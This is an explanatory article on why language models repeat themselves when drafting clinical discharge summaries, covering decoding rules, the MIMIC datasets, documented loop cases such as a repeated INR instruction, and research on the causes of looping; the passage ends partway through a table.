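# Repetition in AI-generated clinical notes: why language models loop and what it means for patient safety

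## How a language model writes a discharge summary, and what counts as repetition

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Repetition in AI-generated clinical notes is a fault in which the model writes the same phrase or statement again when nothing in the patient's history calls for it. It may repeat a date phrase, a procedure or an instruction to the patient, sometimes until the software cuts the text off. The fault matters most in long notes. Of these, researchers have studied the discharge summary most closely, which clinicians write when a patient leaves hospital to tell the next clinicians what happened and what must be done next.

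Some hospitals already use models to draft discharge summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) describes a tool built into the record system of a Dutch academic hospital. Eight clinicians compared 292 of its summaries with the ones physicians had written for the same stays, without knowing which was which. Total quality scores did not differ, but both reviewers of a case trusted the physician's version 95.5% of the time and the generated version 85.3% of the time.

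### What the document contains and who acts on it

In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires six things in a discharge summary. *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries* (Chatterton, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists them as the reason for hospitalization, significant findings, procedures and treatments, the patient's condition at discharge, instructions for the patient and family, and the attending physician's signature. Most summaries also include a medication list and a follow-up plan. British summaries are similar. According to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026), they typically contain patient details, diagnoses, a clinical summary, medications, allergies and pathology results, and the hospitals in the study add a section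 headed "plan and requested actions".

Most attempts to automate discharge summaries focus on the two sections that consist mainly of prose. The hospital course is an account of the stay for other clinicians, and the discharge instructions cover what the patient should do at home about diet, medicines and appointments. In *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) chose these two sections for a public competition because clinicians cannot readily copy them from earlier notes and have to write them from scratch.

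The main reader of a discharge summary is the patient's primary care doctor, who usually played no part in the hospital stay. Earlier studies cited by Chatterton and colleagues found that hospital and outpatient doctors speak directly in only 23 to 38% of cases, so the primary care doctor usually has to rely on the summary. The 20 Californian doctors Chatterton and colleagues interviewed use it to decide which pending laboratory and pathology results to chase, which referrals to place, and whether a nodule found by chance on a scan needs another look. They also use it to work out whether the hospital stopped a drug on purpose or left it off the list by mistake, and when a course of antibiotics or blood thinners should end. One doctor had to search the records to learn that a patient was meant to take colchicine, a gout drug, for three months. Several wanted start and stop dates for treatments,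 because a duration alone doesn't show when treatment began.

British general practitioners (GPs) seem to value the same things. In *What makes a "successful" or "unsuccessful" discharge letter?*, 69.7% of the letters they judged successful set out a plan for the GP, compared with 53.2% of the unsuccessful ones. Medication changes appeared in 61.5% of the successful letters and 48.9% of the unsuccessful ones.

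A discharge summary therefore covers both the hospital stay and what comes next, and the second part is difficult for a model to write. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) broke the physician-written summaries of 200 admissions into 33,522 separate facts and searched the earlier notes for each one. They found support for only 18.8%. The rest may still be correct, since much of it may be decisions from the day of discharge or a doctor's synthesis that nobody had written down before. But a model that receives only the notes has no source for this material, and the two models they tested mostly left it out. Their drafts contained 3,603 and 4,340 facts without identified support, compared with 27,221 in the physicians' summaries.

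### One token at a time

To produce a draft, the software first splits its input, meaning the instructions and the patient's notes, into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Short common words are usually one token, while a drug name may take three or four. The model then calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. For example, *BioMamba*, a family of small models for biomedical text, has a vocabulary of 50,280 tokens (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution.

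A decoding rule picks one token from that distribution. The software appends it to the text, and the model calculates a new distribution from the text as it now stands. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just produced. Ordinary generation has no step for deleting earlier text, so every phrase the model writes becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

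A draft ends when the decoding rule picks a special end-of-text token, which has a probability at every step like any other token. It also ends when it reaches the output limit, a maximum number of tokens that the operator sets, even if the text is incomplete. Yue and colleagues limited their models to 128 tokens, and some drafts stopped partway through the discharge medications.

A high token limit lets a loop run longer. Dua and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens. In *MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC*, a collection of 270,033 hospital notes (Aali, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025), the average hospital course is 564 tokens long. Suppose a model with the 2,048-token limit writes 564 tokens of sensible text and then starts repeating a twelve-token sentence. If it never produces the end-of-text token, it can write about 120 copies before it reaches the limit.

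### Greedy decoding, temperature and top-p on four words

Here is a simple example of the decoding rule. Suppose a draft so far reads "The patient went", and only four tokens could come next. The numbers are invented and the results are rounded.

| Next token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| to | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
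| back | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| upstairs | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "home" every time, and the same notes should give the same draft on every run. But it looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a better sentence that begins with a less probable word, as *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, points out.

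Temperature belongs to the other family of rules, which draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability. It reshapes the distribution before the draw. If u is a token's score and t the temperature, the new probability is exp(u/t) divided by the sum of exp(u/t) over all tokens. This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the four probabilities become 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025. Dividing by their sum, 0.365, gives "home" a probability of 0.68. A temperature of 2 flattens the distribution, and "upstairs" rises from one chance in twenty to about one in eight. No temperature above zero changes the candidates' order. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "home" approaches 1, which is why software treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

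Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and removes the rest. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) because the tail of a real distribution holds tens of thousands of improbable tokens, which together are drawn often enough to derail a text. With p at 0.9, "home" and "to" reach only 0.80, so the rule also keeps "back", which brings the total to 0.95, and removes "upstairs". The software then divides the three remaining probabilities by 0.95 so that they add up to 1, and draws one token.

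The size of that group changes at every step. If "home" had started with a probability of 0.92, it would have met the threshold alone, and the draw would have had only one possible result. Temperature and top-p also interact. With a temperature of 0.5, "home" and "to" have a combined probability of 0.93, so a top-p of 0.9 leaves two candidates instead of three.

Clinical experiments often remove chance from decoding. Dua and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and a top-p of 1, which amounts to greedy decoding. Yue and colleagues decoded greedily for their main comparison, but also tested top-p sampling at 0.95, which they call a standard setting for open-ended clinical text in deployment. A result about repetition under one of these rules may not hold under the other.

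### Fine-tuning and the MIMIC records

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task, such as hospital notes paired with the summaries clinicians wrote from them. At each position in an example summary, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token the clinician wrote next more probable.

Real patient records are hard to share, so much of the field takes its examples from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a series of databases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV-Note*, released 331,794 of its discharge summaries, covering 145,915 patients. They replaced each name or other identifying detail with three underscores. Researchers who complete a training course and sign an agreement can use the notes.

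*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of clinical summarization and found that half used MIMIC and 23 mentioned fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues ran their competition on data from 109,168 MIMIC admissions. Newer work still uses MIMIC. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* (Naemi and Sahafi, 2025) compared 16 models on these notes, and Dua and colleagues used the older MIMIC-III release in late 2026.

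Much of what researchers know about generated discharge summaries comes from one hospital's way of writing them. Studies on other records can be very small. Carenzo and colleagues had GPT-4 write summaries from the records of a London hospital group, and resident physicians reviewed nine of them in the final test. They would have signed eight, five of those only after minor changes. Nine summaries are too few to estimate how often an occasional fault occurs.

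### Four kinds of repetition

Text can recur in clinical notes for different reasons, and only some of them are faults. A hypothetical 71-year-old woman comes in with pneumonia, develops an irregular heartbeat and goes home on a blood thinner.

A **loop** is the same span of text produced again and again in direct succession:

> Patient started apixaban on hospital day 3. Patient started apixaban on hospital day 3. Patient started apixaban on hospital day 3.

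The repeated text can be shorter than a sentence ("on hospital day 3, on hospital day 3") or as long as a paragraph, and anyone who reads the passage will notice it.

**Scattered repetition** is the same statement returning later in the note, with other text between:

> Chest CT showed a 6 mm nodule. Her fever settled on antibiotics and she walked without oxygen. Chest CT showed a 6 mm nodule.

In a real draft, the two sentences may be a page apart. Each is fine by itself, but a reader may wonder whether the second refers to another scan.

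**Stock phrasing** recurs across many notes, though it may appear only once in each:

> It was a pleasure to look after you during your stay.

Clinicians write this way because they reuse stock polite phrases and many hospitals supply a template. *A Quality Improvement Approach to Improving Discharge Documentation* describes one such template, with fixed fields for items like the discharge date and free-text boxes for the hospital course. A reader would notice the repetition only by comparing many notes.

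**Legitimate repetition** is wording that recurs because the facts do:

> Apixaban 5 mg PO BID. Metoprolol 25 mg PO BID. Lisinopril 10 mg PO DAILY. Atorvastatin 40 mg PO DAILY.

PO means by mouth, and BID means twice a day. Real lists look like this; one MIMIC summary that Yue and colleagues print includes the line "Clopidogrel 75 mg PO DAILY". Dates also repeat. If the patient had a scan, a new drug and a cardiology visit on hospital day 3, a careful note may mention that day three times.

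Models produce both loops and scattered repetition in clinical text, and these are the failures that matter here. They are hard to remove because clinical text also contains legitimate repetition. The usual way to measure repetition is to count recurring runs of words, but this counts "mg PO DAILY" in the list above just as it counts a loop. A program that discourages any word already on the page will discourage the second "DAILY" as well as the second copy of the apixaban sentence.

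A human editor can check what information the note would lose without the later copy. Deleting the second and third copies of the apixaban sentence would lose nothing, but deleting the last two words of the atorvastatin line would remove how to take the drug and how often. This is harder to judge when a statement appears once in the hospital course, for the doctor, and again in the instructions, for the patient. The nodule probably belongs in both places. A list that is supposed to repeat words can also contain a real fault. If "Lisinopril 10 mg PO DAILY" appears twice among a dozen lines of the same form, the duplicate line is an error even though most of the repeated words in the list are correct.

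## Documented cases in generated clinical text

Melamud and Shivade (2019), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models*, trained a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, on MIMIC-III discharge summaries to produce artificial notes that researchers could share without exposing real patients. With feedback from a clinician, they judged that the sections came mostly in the right order and that numbered medication lists were among the better parts. But lists often contained the same entry, such as a symptom, twice. The software drew each word at random from the model's distribution, so greedy decoding can't explain these duplicates.

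Later studies also document loops.

### The INR loop and other BioMamba cases

The most detailed examples come from Yue and colleagues. The current version of their paper, from 2026, covers Mamba models of five sizes, from 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), all small by current standards. Most language models are Transformers, which compare each token with the earlier ones directly. A Mamba model instead carries forward a compressed summary of the text so far.

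Yue and colleagues built BioMamba by further training Mamba2, a general-purpose model family, on a mixture that was 80% abstracts of biomedical papers from PubMed. They then fine-tuned both families on 32,893 examples from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries and tested them on two tasks. In note completion, the model receives the first half of a summary and continues it. In discharge generation, it receives what clinicians knew at admission, such as the history, examination and laboratory results, and writes the discharge sections. Each test used 500 notes from patients outside the training data, with greedy decoding and a limit of 128 new tokens.

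The paper describes six cases in detail, all from models with 1.3 billion parameters. The table compares Mamba2 before and after clinical fine-tuning.

| Text the model had to write | Original Mamba2 | Mamba2 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | Applies "RRR", a description of heart rhythm, to the lungs, abdomen and urinary system | Plausible findings for each organ |
| Laboratory results | Repeats two blood test entries | Correct format, some tests missing |
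| Recovery after a transplant | Describes the discharge twice, with an incomplete medication list | Reasonable medication lists |
| Discharge after artery surgery | Repeats details of a stent | Partial discharge text, no medication list |
| Discharge after bowel surgery | Repeats meaningless laboratory values | Laboratory results, no hospital course or medications |
| Discharge after orthopedic surgery | Repeats a template about dressings and staple removal | Repeats an instruction about a blood test six or more times |

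The original model repeated itself in all six cases. In the artery case, surgeons had worked on the leg's blood vessels in a patient with a foot ulcer. Where the physician's text had a medication list, the model repeated the phrase "8 x 80 mm Innova stent post dilated with a 7 mm balloon" and never reached the discharge content. In the transplant case, the model wrote twice that the patient had gone home on metoprolol, a laxative suppository and oxycodone. The statement reads normally the first time, and a reader could easily mistake the second for an editing error.

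Fine-tuning removed most of this repetition, but the orthopedic case got worse in one respect. The fine-tuned model began with a sensible plan to prevent blood clots after the operation, with four weeks of Coumadin (warfarin, a blood thinner) and monitoring of the international normalized ratio (INR). It then wrote "Please have your INR checked on" at least six times. The INR test compares how long a patient's blood takes to clot with a normal value. Doctors use it to adjust the warfarin dose, because too little leaves the patient at risk of clots and too much can cause bleeding.

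A patient on warfarin needs this instruction, but only once. As Yue and colleagues print it, the phrase stops where a date should follow, so repeating it doesn't tell the patient when to go. Six copies of the six-word phrase take up at least 36 of the 128 tokens available for the draft, more than a quarter. The output stopped at that limit, so the example doesn't show how long the loop would have continued.

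The fine-tuned BioMamba model's draft for the same patient did not loop. It gave one instruction each about Coumadin, the usual home medications, the primary care doctor and physical therapy. However, it specified two weeks of Coumadin, while the looping draft specified four. The excerpt from the physician's summary covers diet, temperature and pain control, so it doesn't show which duration was right.

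### What BioMamba's repetition rates measure

Yue and colleagues chose the six cases as illustrations, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. For that they report a repeated-4-gram rate, the share of four-word runs in a text that repeat an earlier one. They measured it on discharge generation with the fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter models, using top-p sampling instead of greedy decoding:

| Setting | Mamba2, fine-tuned | BioMamba, fine-tuned |
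|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.040 | 0.036 |

Both rates fall by roughly half when p rises from 0.9 to 0.95. The difference between the two models is small and changes direction, so the extra biomedical training had no consistent effect on this measure.

In the INR loop, six copies of "Please have your INR checked on" make 36 words and 33 runs of four words. Only six of those runs are distinct, so the rate is 1 − 6/33, or 0.82. An average of 0.071 could arise if every draft repeated a few short runs, including harmless ones from medication lists, or if about one draft in twelve consisted entirely of a loop like this one and the others repeated nothing. The second case would be much worse for patients, and the average alone can't rule it out.

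Yue and colleagues report no corresponding rate for greedy decoding, the setting that produced the INR loop. They explain that under greedy decoding both models "collapse to similar low-diversity outputs", so the measure wouldn't separate them. That is a fair reason to leave the rate out of a comparison between two models, but the omission doesn't help a hospital that wants to know how often greedy drafts repeat. Elsewhere in the paper, they call repetition under greedy decoding "occasional", which is hard to reconcile with a collapse.

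### Repetitive drafts from Llama 2

Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, gave larger models the harder task of writing a whole discharge summary from the notes of a hospital stay. They tested five models on 982 admissions from MIMIC-III. Llama 2 and Mistral were open models with 7 billion parameters that the researchers could run themselves, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were commercial.

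Researchers measured repetition by dividing the number of different words in each draft by the total number of words. The ratio was about 22% for Llama 2 and between 47% and 52% for all the other models. This means each different word appeared four to five times on average in a Llama 2 draft, compared with about twice in the other drafts. Fine-tuning on 20,357 admissions barely changed Llama 2's ratio, from 22.0% to 22.8%.

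Rodrigues and Lopes treat the low ratio as a possible sign of repeated sentences, but it could also reflect length. Longer texts reuse common words such as "the" and "patient" more often, which lowers the ratio even if no sentence recurs. Llama 2's drafts may well have been longer. In a speed test that ran one admission 100 times, the original Llama 2 took 84 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, while Mistral took a steady 18. Rodrigues and Lopes suspect that the method used to extend Llama 2's input window from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens made its times slow and variable. Drafts of very different lengths would have the same effect, as would loops that sometimes ran to the output limit.

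A clinician also read the drafts for three randomly chosen admissions and rated their completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5. The clinician gave both versions of Llama 2 a 1 on every criterion for every admission. Rodrigues and Lopes add that Llama 2's output was often repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. Repetition therefore probably contributed to the low ratio, but ratings from one reader on three admissions aren't enough to show how much. The clinician also worked in Portugal and may not have known all the American abbreviations.

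The paper dates from December 2025, but it covers older models. Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 came out in 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, and their developers have all released newer models since. The Llama 2 result is a warning about a model that few hospitals would now choose, and it is weak evidence about the commercial models that have replaced the ones in the study.

### Wordier notes in Japanese psychiatry

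*Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* (Arihisa, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2026) included somewhat newer commercial models. In the study, 35 psychiatrists and 24 internists each wrote a first outpatient note for two invented patients, one with depression and one with schizophrenia, for a total of 118 notes. The researchers gave the same cases to two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and two smaller models that ran locally, with an instruction to write as a psychiatrist or as an internist.

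The researchers measured repetition in several ways, including the share of two-word sequences that had already appeared in the note and how much a standard compression program could shrink the text. Such programs replace a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so a repetitive note shrinks more. By both measures, the models' notes were more repetitive than the physicians'. The models' notes also used fewer different words per sentence and relied on general terms such as "family" and "symptoms", while psychiatrists named specific findings and drugs.

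Length also complicates this comparison. Every model wrote longer notes than the physicians did, often many times longer, since some internists used only a few words under each heading. Longer notes have more room for repeated word pairs and usually compress better. Arihisa and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples of physicians' notes to check whether the imbalance in the number of notes could explain the result, and the difference in repeated word pairs remained. This check corrects for the number of notes but not for their length.

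The sample of generated notes was also very small. The paper reports eight in one place, but its total of 134 notes implies 16. The repetition results combine all four models, so they don't show whether the commercial models repeated themselves less than the local ones. The local models used random sampling and a mild repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. Even with these settings, the four models as a group repeated themselves more than the physicians did.

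Arihisa and colleagues describe template-like sentences and reused expressions, but report no loops. This fault is milder than the INR line but harder to notice, because each sentence makes sense in context. Developers of summary tools have also had to deal with repetition. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* describes a system that builds a summary through a series of prompts. In one example, the output opens with a note that two sections have been revised so that no content appears in both. Apparently the first version duplicated some content, or the developers expected it to.

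### Repeated answers in unfinished reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a loop in that reasoning can prevent the answer from appearing. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, which they had adapted to maternal and child health. They asked it for a diagnosis for each of 434 short case descriptions, using greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens.

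After fine-tuning, the model failed to produce a usable answer in 93 cases. After a further round of training that rewarded clinically correct responses, it failed in 94. The model did not finish its reasoning in any of the failed attempts. Almost all reached the token limit, and the few that stopped earlier ended in a block of 8 to 32 tokens repeated three times in a row.

One of these cases concerned a newborn with a defect in the abdominal wall. The model compared gastroschisis, in which the bowel protrudes without a covering, with omphalocele, in which a sac covers it. The comparison was reasonable, and the model settled on gastroschisis. It then wrote "Let's go with gastroschisis" repeatedly, with brief checks for other conditions in between that added no new details from the case.

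To find out how common this was, Adewuyi and colleagues looked at the last 500 tokens of reasoning. The model announced the same choice at least twice in 35 of the 75 failed attempts from which they could extract a diagnosis, compared with 15 of the 340 successful ones. Counting mentions of the diagnosis did not help distinguish failures from successes, because a model has to name a diagnosis to discuss it. The name appeared at least twice in 71 of the failures and 338 of the successes.

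The median repeated-4-gram rate was also higher in the failed attempts, at about 0.5 compared with 0.05 in the successful ones. Some of that gap reflects length, since the failures ran to the limit and long texts contain more repeats. Human readers also found redundancy difficult to judge. Two clinicians reviewed 35 selected cases and marked those in which the reasoning went over the same possibilities at least three times without new information. At least one of them marked 20 cases, but both marked only seven.

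The model had usually reached a diagnosis before it began repeating itself, so the repetition was mostly a failure to stop. When the software ended the reasoning and asked for an answer, the answer matched the extracted diagnosis in 67 of the 75 cases.

Clinicians would not normally see this diagnostic reasoning in a patient's record, but a model that reasons before it drafts a discharge summary could use up its token limit in the same way and leave the summary empty or incomplete.

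Tools that write visit notes from recorded conversations could also introduce repetition during transcription. A speech recognition model produces the transcript, and many such models also generate text one token at a time. If the transcript contains a loop, the model that writes the note receives the repeated phrase as part of the patient's account. It might drop the extra copies or record that the patient mentioned a symptom several times. The studies of discharge summaries described here don't test this, because their models start from written notes.

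### How often generated notes repeat themselves

The clear loops in these studies came from small, old or lightly adapted models. A fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters produced the INR line, and Llama 2 produced the most repetitive full summaries. The *MamaReason* model is larger and more recent, but Adewuyi and colleagues adapted it by training a limited set of added parameters, and they counted repetition in its reasoning. None of these studies measured how often a system in routine hospital use repeats itself in a finished note.

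Some current projects still run models under conditions similar to those in which researchers have seen loops. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* tested models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on discharge summaries from real hospital data, because not every hospital can run a larger one. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* describes a system for newborn intensive care that uses GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, at a temperature of 0. Neither choice means that a system will loop.

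Evidence from ordinary text suggests that newer and larger models can still loop. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with models that reason at length. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes models of up to 31 billion parameters that loop until they reach the output limit.

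Two other papers give rates for non-clinical settings. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text, often with long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of outputs when the prompt set no topic. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that 6% of answers from a commercial model repeated a run of eight tokens or words. That criterion is loose enough that an ordinary medication list in a discharge summary could meet it.

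*One Byte, One Token* also shows how easily a small test can miss the problem. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, repeated itself in two of ten attempts at a long task in Chinese, but in none of a separate set of three. If the true rate was 20%, three attempts would show no repetition about half the time. The paper therefore recommends at least ten attempts.

Ten would be far too few to detect a rarer fault. If one discharge summary in a hundred contained a loop, a set of nine, the number that the London physicians reviewed, would have a 91% chance of containing none. The 292 summaries in the Dutch comparison would have about a 5% chance. A hospital would need to check about 300 drafts from its own system, with its own settings, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loop.

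## How one repeated phrase makes the next copy more likely

The model wrote "Please have your INR checked on" six times. The first repetition, where it wrote "Please" instead of a date, needs a separate explanation from the later ones, which came when the text already contained the phrase several times.

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) examined 1,000 texts generated during a study of pruned models, which engineers have shrunk by removing some of the parameters. It located the point where each loop began and found that a minimal change there could often prevent the loop. Loops are much harder to escape later on.

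Research on both questions mostly uses small open models and mostly tests them on trivia, mathematics or ordinary prose. None of the experiments on causes described here used clinical notes.

### Early explanations for the first repeat

In 2019 Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem by showing that rules that always seek the most probable text, such as greedy decoding, produce bland and repetitive passages. This was odd because the models had learned from human writing, in which people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a rate of 0.02% for such repetition in a large collection of Wikipedia articles.

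Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) gave the first mathematical account of repetition in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*. They drastically simplified text generation to a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. Under greedy decoding, each word then has exactly one successor, so once a word recurs, everything that followed it the first time must follow again. If "on" leads to "your", "your" to "INR", "INR" to "checked" and "checked" back to "on", the text repeats those four words indefinitely.

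For other decoding rules, they defined an average repetition probability:

R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

B is a table of the probability that each word follows each other word, and ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. Raising B to the power 2k gives the probabilities for 2k steps ahead, which is how many steps it takes to go twice round a loop of k words. The trace, tr, adds up the probabilities of being back at the starting word after those steps. The divisor spreads this total over the available routes. Greedy decoding allows only one next word, so ζn is 1, the divisor stays at 1 and the sum can grow without limit.

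Fu and colleagues attribute much of the repetition to language itself. Some words are likely to follow many others, so a text keeps returning to them. In a medication list, "PO" would be such a word, since it follows almost every dose. When the researchers merged the worst of these word pairs into single units, repetition fell in both translation and general text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) groups this account with others that trace loops to the training text, including repetition in that text, and contrasts them with accounts that look for the cause inside the trained network.

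The main weakness of the Markov account is that real models condition on the whole text. Fu and colleagues extended their result to such models by assuming that each step's probabilities differ from the chain's only by small random amounts that average zero. Xu, Liu and colleagues objected that Holtzman and colleagues had already seen repetition reinforce itself, which requires a longer memory than a Markov chain has. Their own measurements, described below, make the assumption hard to defend, because inside a loop the differences nearly all favor the same phrase. The Markov analysis explains how greedy decoding can return to an earlier word, but not why the model's confidence grows with each return.

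### Repetition when the model runs out of facts

A model may also repeat itself because it has no correct answer to give. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Loops to Oops* by asking models for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have five. They wrote 95 such questions, each with at most 15 correct answers, and used greedy decoding. In another test, they asked for the works of invented people, such as a manga artist named Haru Tanemura, so no answer could be right.

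The models rarely stopped when they ran out of answers. Within a single list, they tended to give correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. In Pythia, a family of research models trained on the same data in different sizes, the smaller models mostly repeated earlier answers, while the larger ones invented new answers. On questions about the invented people, the share of made-up answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Longer training and training to follow instructions also shifted models from repeating answers toward inventing them, although the largest Llama 3 model often ended its list early or changed the subject.

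Less repetition is therefore not always an improvement. Drawing tokens at random also reduced repeats in these experiments, but it produced more false statements. A clinician will immediately notice an instruction repeated six times, but could miss a plausible invented date in a single instruction and leave it in the patient's record.

Newer models still show the pattern. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues asked Gemma 4 models for lists that can be completed correctly, such as the 88 official constellations. In one run, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for each of the remaining 41, still numbering them correctly. When the researchers allowed longer outputs and suppressed the simpler loops, the two largest models sometimes generated thousands of tokens returning to one fact they could not recall.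 The researchers think missing knowledge is a likely reason for the loops, but their experiments don't establish this.

### Hard steps and easy ones

A model can struggle because it lacks facts, or because it has all the information it needs but fails to work out the next step. Pipis, Garg and colleagues studied the second case in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, using problems from a mathematics contest for American high-school students. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted an answer as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

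All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, and less as the temperature rose. These are the rates at temperature 0 for two groups of models:

| Models | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 and its teacher, QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% |

The developers of OpenThinker3 trained the two smaller models in the second row (the students) on reasoning written by QwQ-32B (the teacher). A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. The smallest student looped more than seven times as often, which Pipis and colleagues take as evidence that imperfect learning is a key cause of looping. This student looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest.

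Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." The fine-tuned Gemma model in *MamaReason* also started repeating itself once it had settled on gastroschisis. Difficulty therefore can't fully explain looping, because some loops begin after the model has reached its answer.

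To show how imperfect learning could cause a loop, Pipis and colleagues trained a small Transformer from scratch on a puzzle. In the puzzle, a start point leads to a hub with five outgoing paths, one of which leads to the goal. At each step, the walks used as training examples move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn because it is always the same move. The model also has to learn which of the five paths to take from the hub, but this kind of training largely fails to teach it.

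A model that can't distinguish the paths does best, on average, by dividing the 0.7 equally among them. Each path then gets 0.14, while jumping back keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore jumps back every time it reaches the hub, even though the training walks moved forward more than twice as often as they went back. In general, if the easy move has probability p and the model can't distinguish among n hard moves, each hard move gets (1 − p)/n, and greedy decoding picks the easy move whenever p is larger than (1 − p)/n.

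The trained model largely behaved this way. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5% of attempts, below the 20% expected from picking a path at random. Looping almost vanished on a version with shorter paths, which the model could learn. Higher temperatures also reduced looping, but the model still hadn't learned the right path. Even when trained on walks that explored wrong paths, the model produced walks averaging 67.4 tokens at a temperature of 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

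A second version of the puzzle removed the hard choice. The training walks picked any of the five paths at random and went back to try again if they reached the wrong end. The model only had to learn a probability of 0.2 for each path, and it came close. But a path that was slightly too probable on one visit to the hub tended to be slightly too probable on the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing it. On average, the model visited the path it chose most often about 12 times per walk, and it reached the goal in 44% of attempts. Every nonzero temperature tested raised the success rate to about 99%.

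The second most probable path also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes it. The persistence therefore comes at least partly from what the model has learned, and not entirely from copying its own earlier choice.

In a revised version of the paper, the researchers corrected an error in how the puzzle experiments handled padding, the filler tokens that make training examples equally long. They retrained the affected models, and the main conclusions held. The evidence linking the puzzle to real models is weaker. It comes from detailed examples from two contest problems, in which a student model kept restating a known fact or returning to the same mistake.

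### Circular reasoning and the dispute over model size

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, also trace loops to an impasse. They wrote 700 tasks to provoke loops, including long divisions, square roots to many decimal places and logical paradoxes. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model looped on 62% of these tasks but on only 6.7% of problems from the 2025 edition of the same mathematics contest.

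The researchers grouped the sentences in a looping answer by the model's internal state as it produced each one. Before any exact repetition began, the answer kept returning to the same few groups, restating the same ideas in different words. Words that open a new attempt, such as "But" and "Wait", also became unusually frequent. The model could not solve the problem and kept starting again until the restatements became identical. If clinical drafts develop in the same way, a follow-up plan that makes the same point in several wordings could be an early sign of a loop.

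On model size, the two papers disagree. Pipis and colleagues found less looping in larger models of the same family, while Duan and colleagues report no significant link with size. Their own figures are more informative when one separates repeated statements from repeated digits:

| Models | Size in billions of parameters | Repeated statements | Repeated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 7 | 44.9% | 17.1% |
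| | 14 | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| | 32 | 36.0% | 14.0% |
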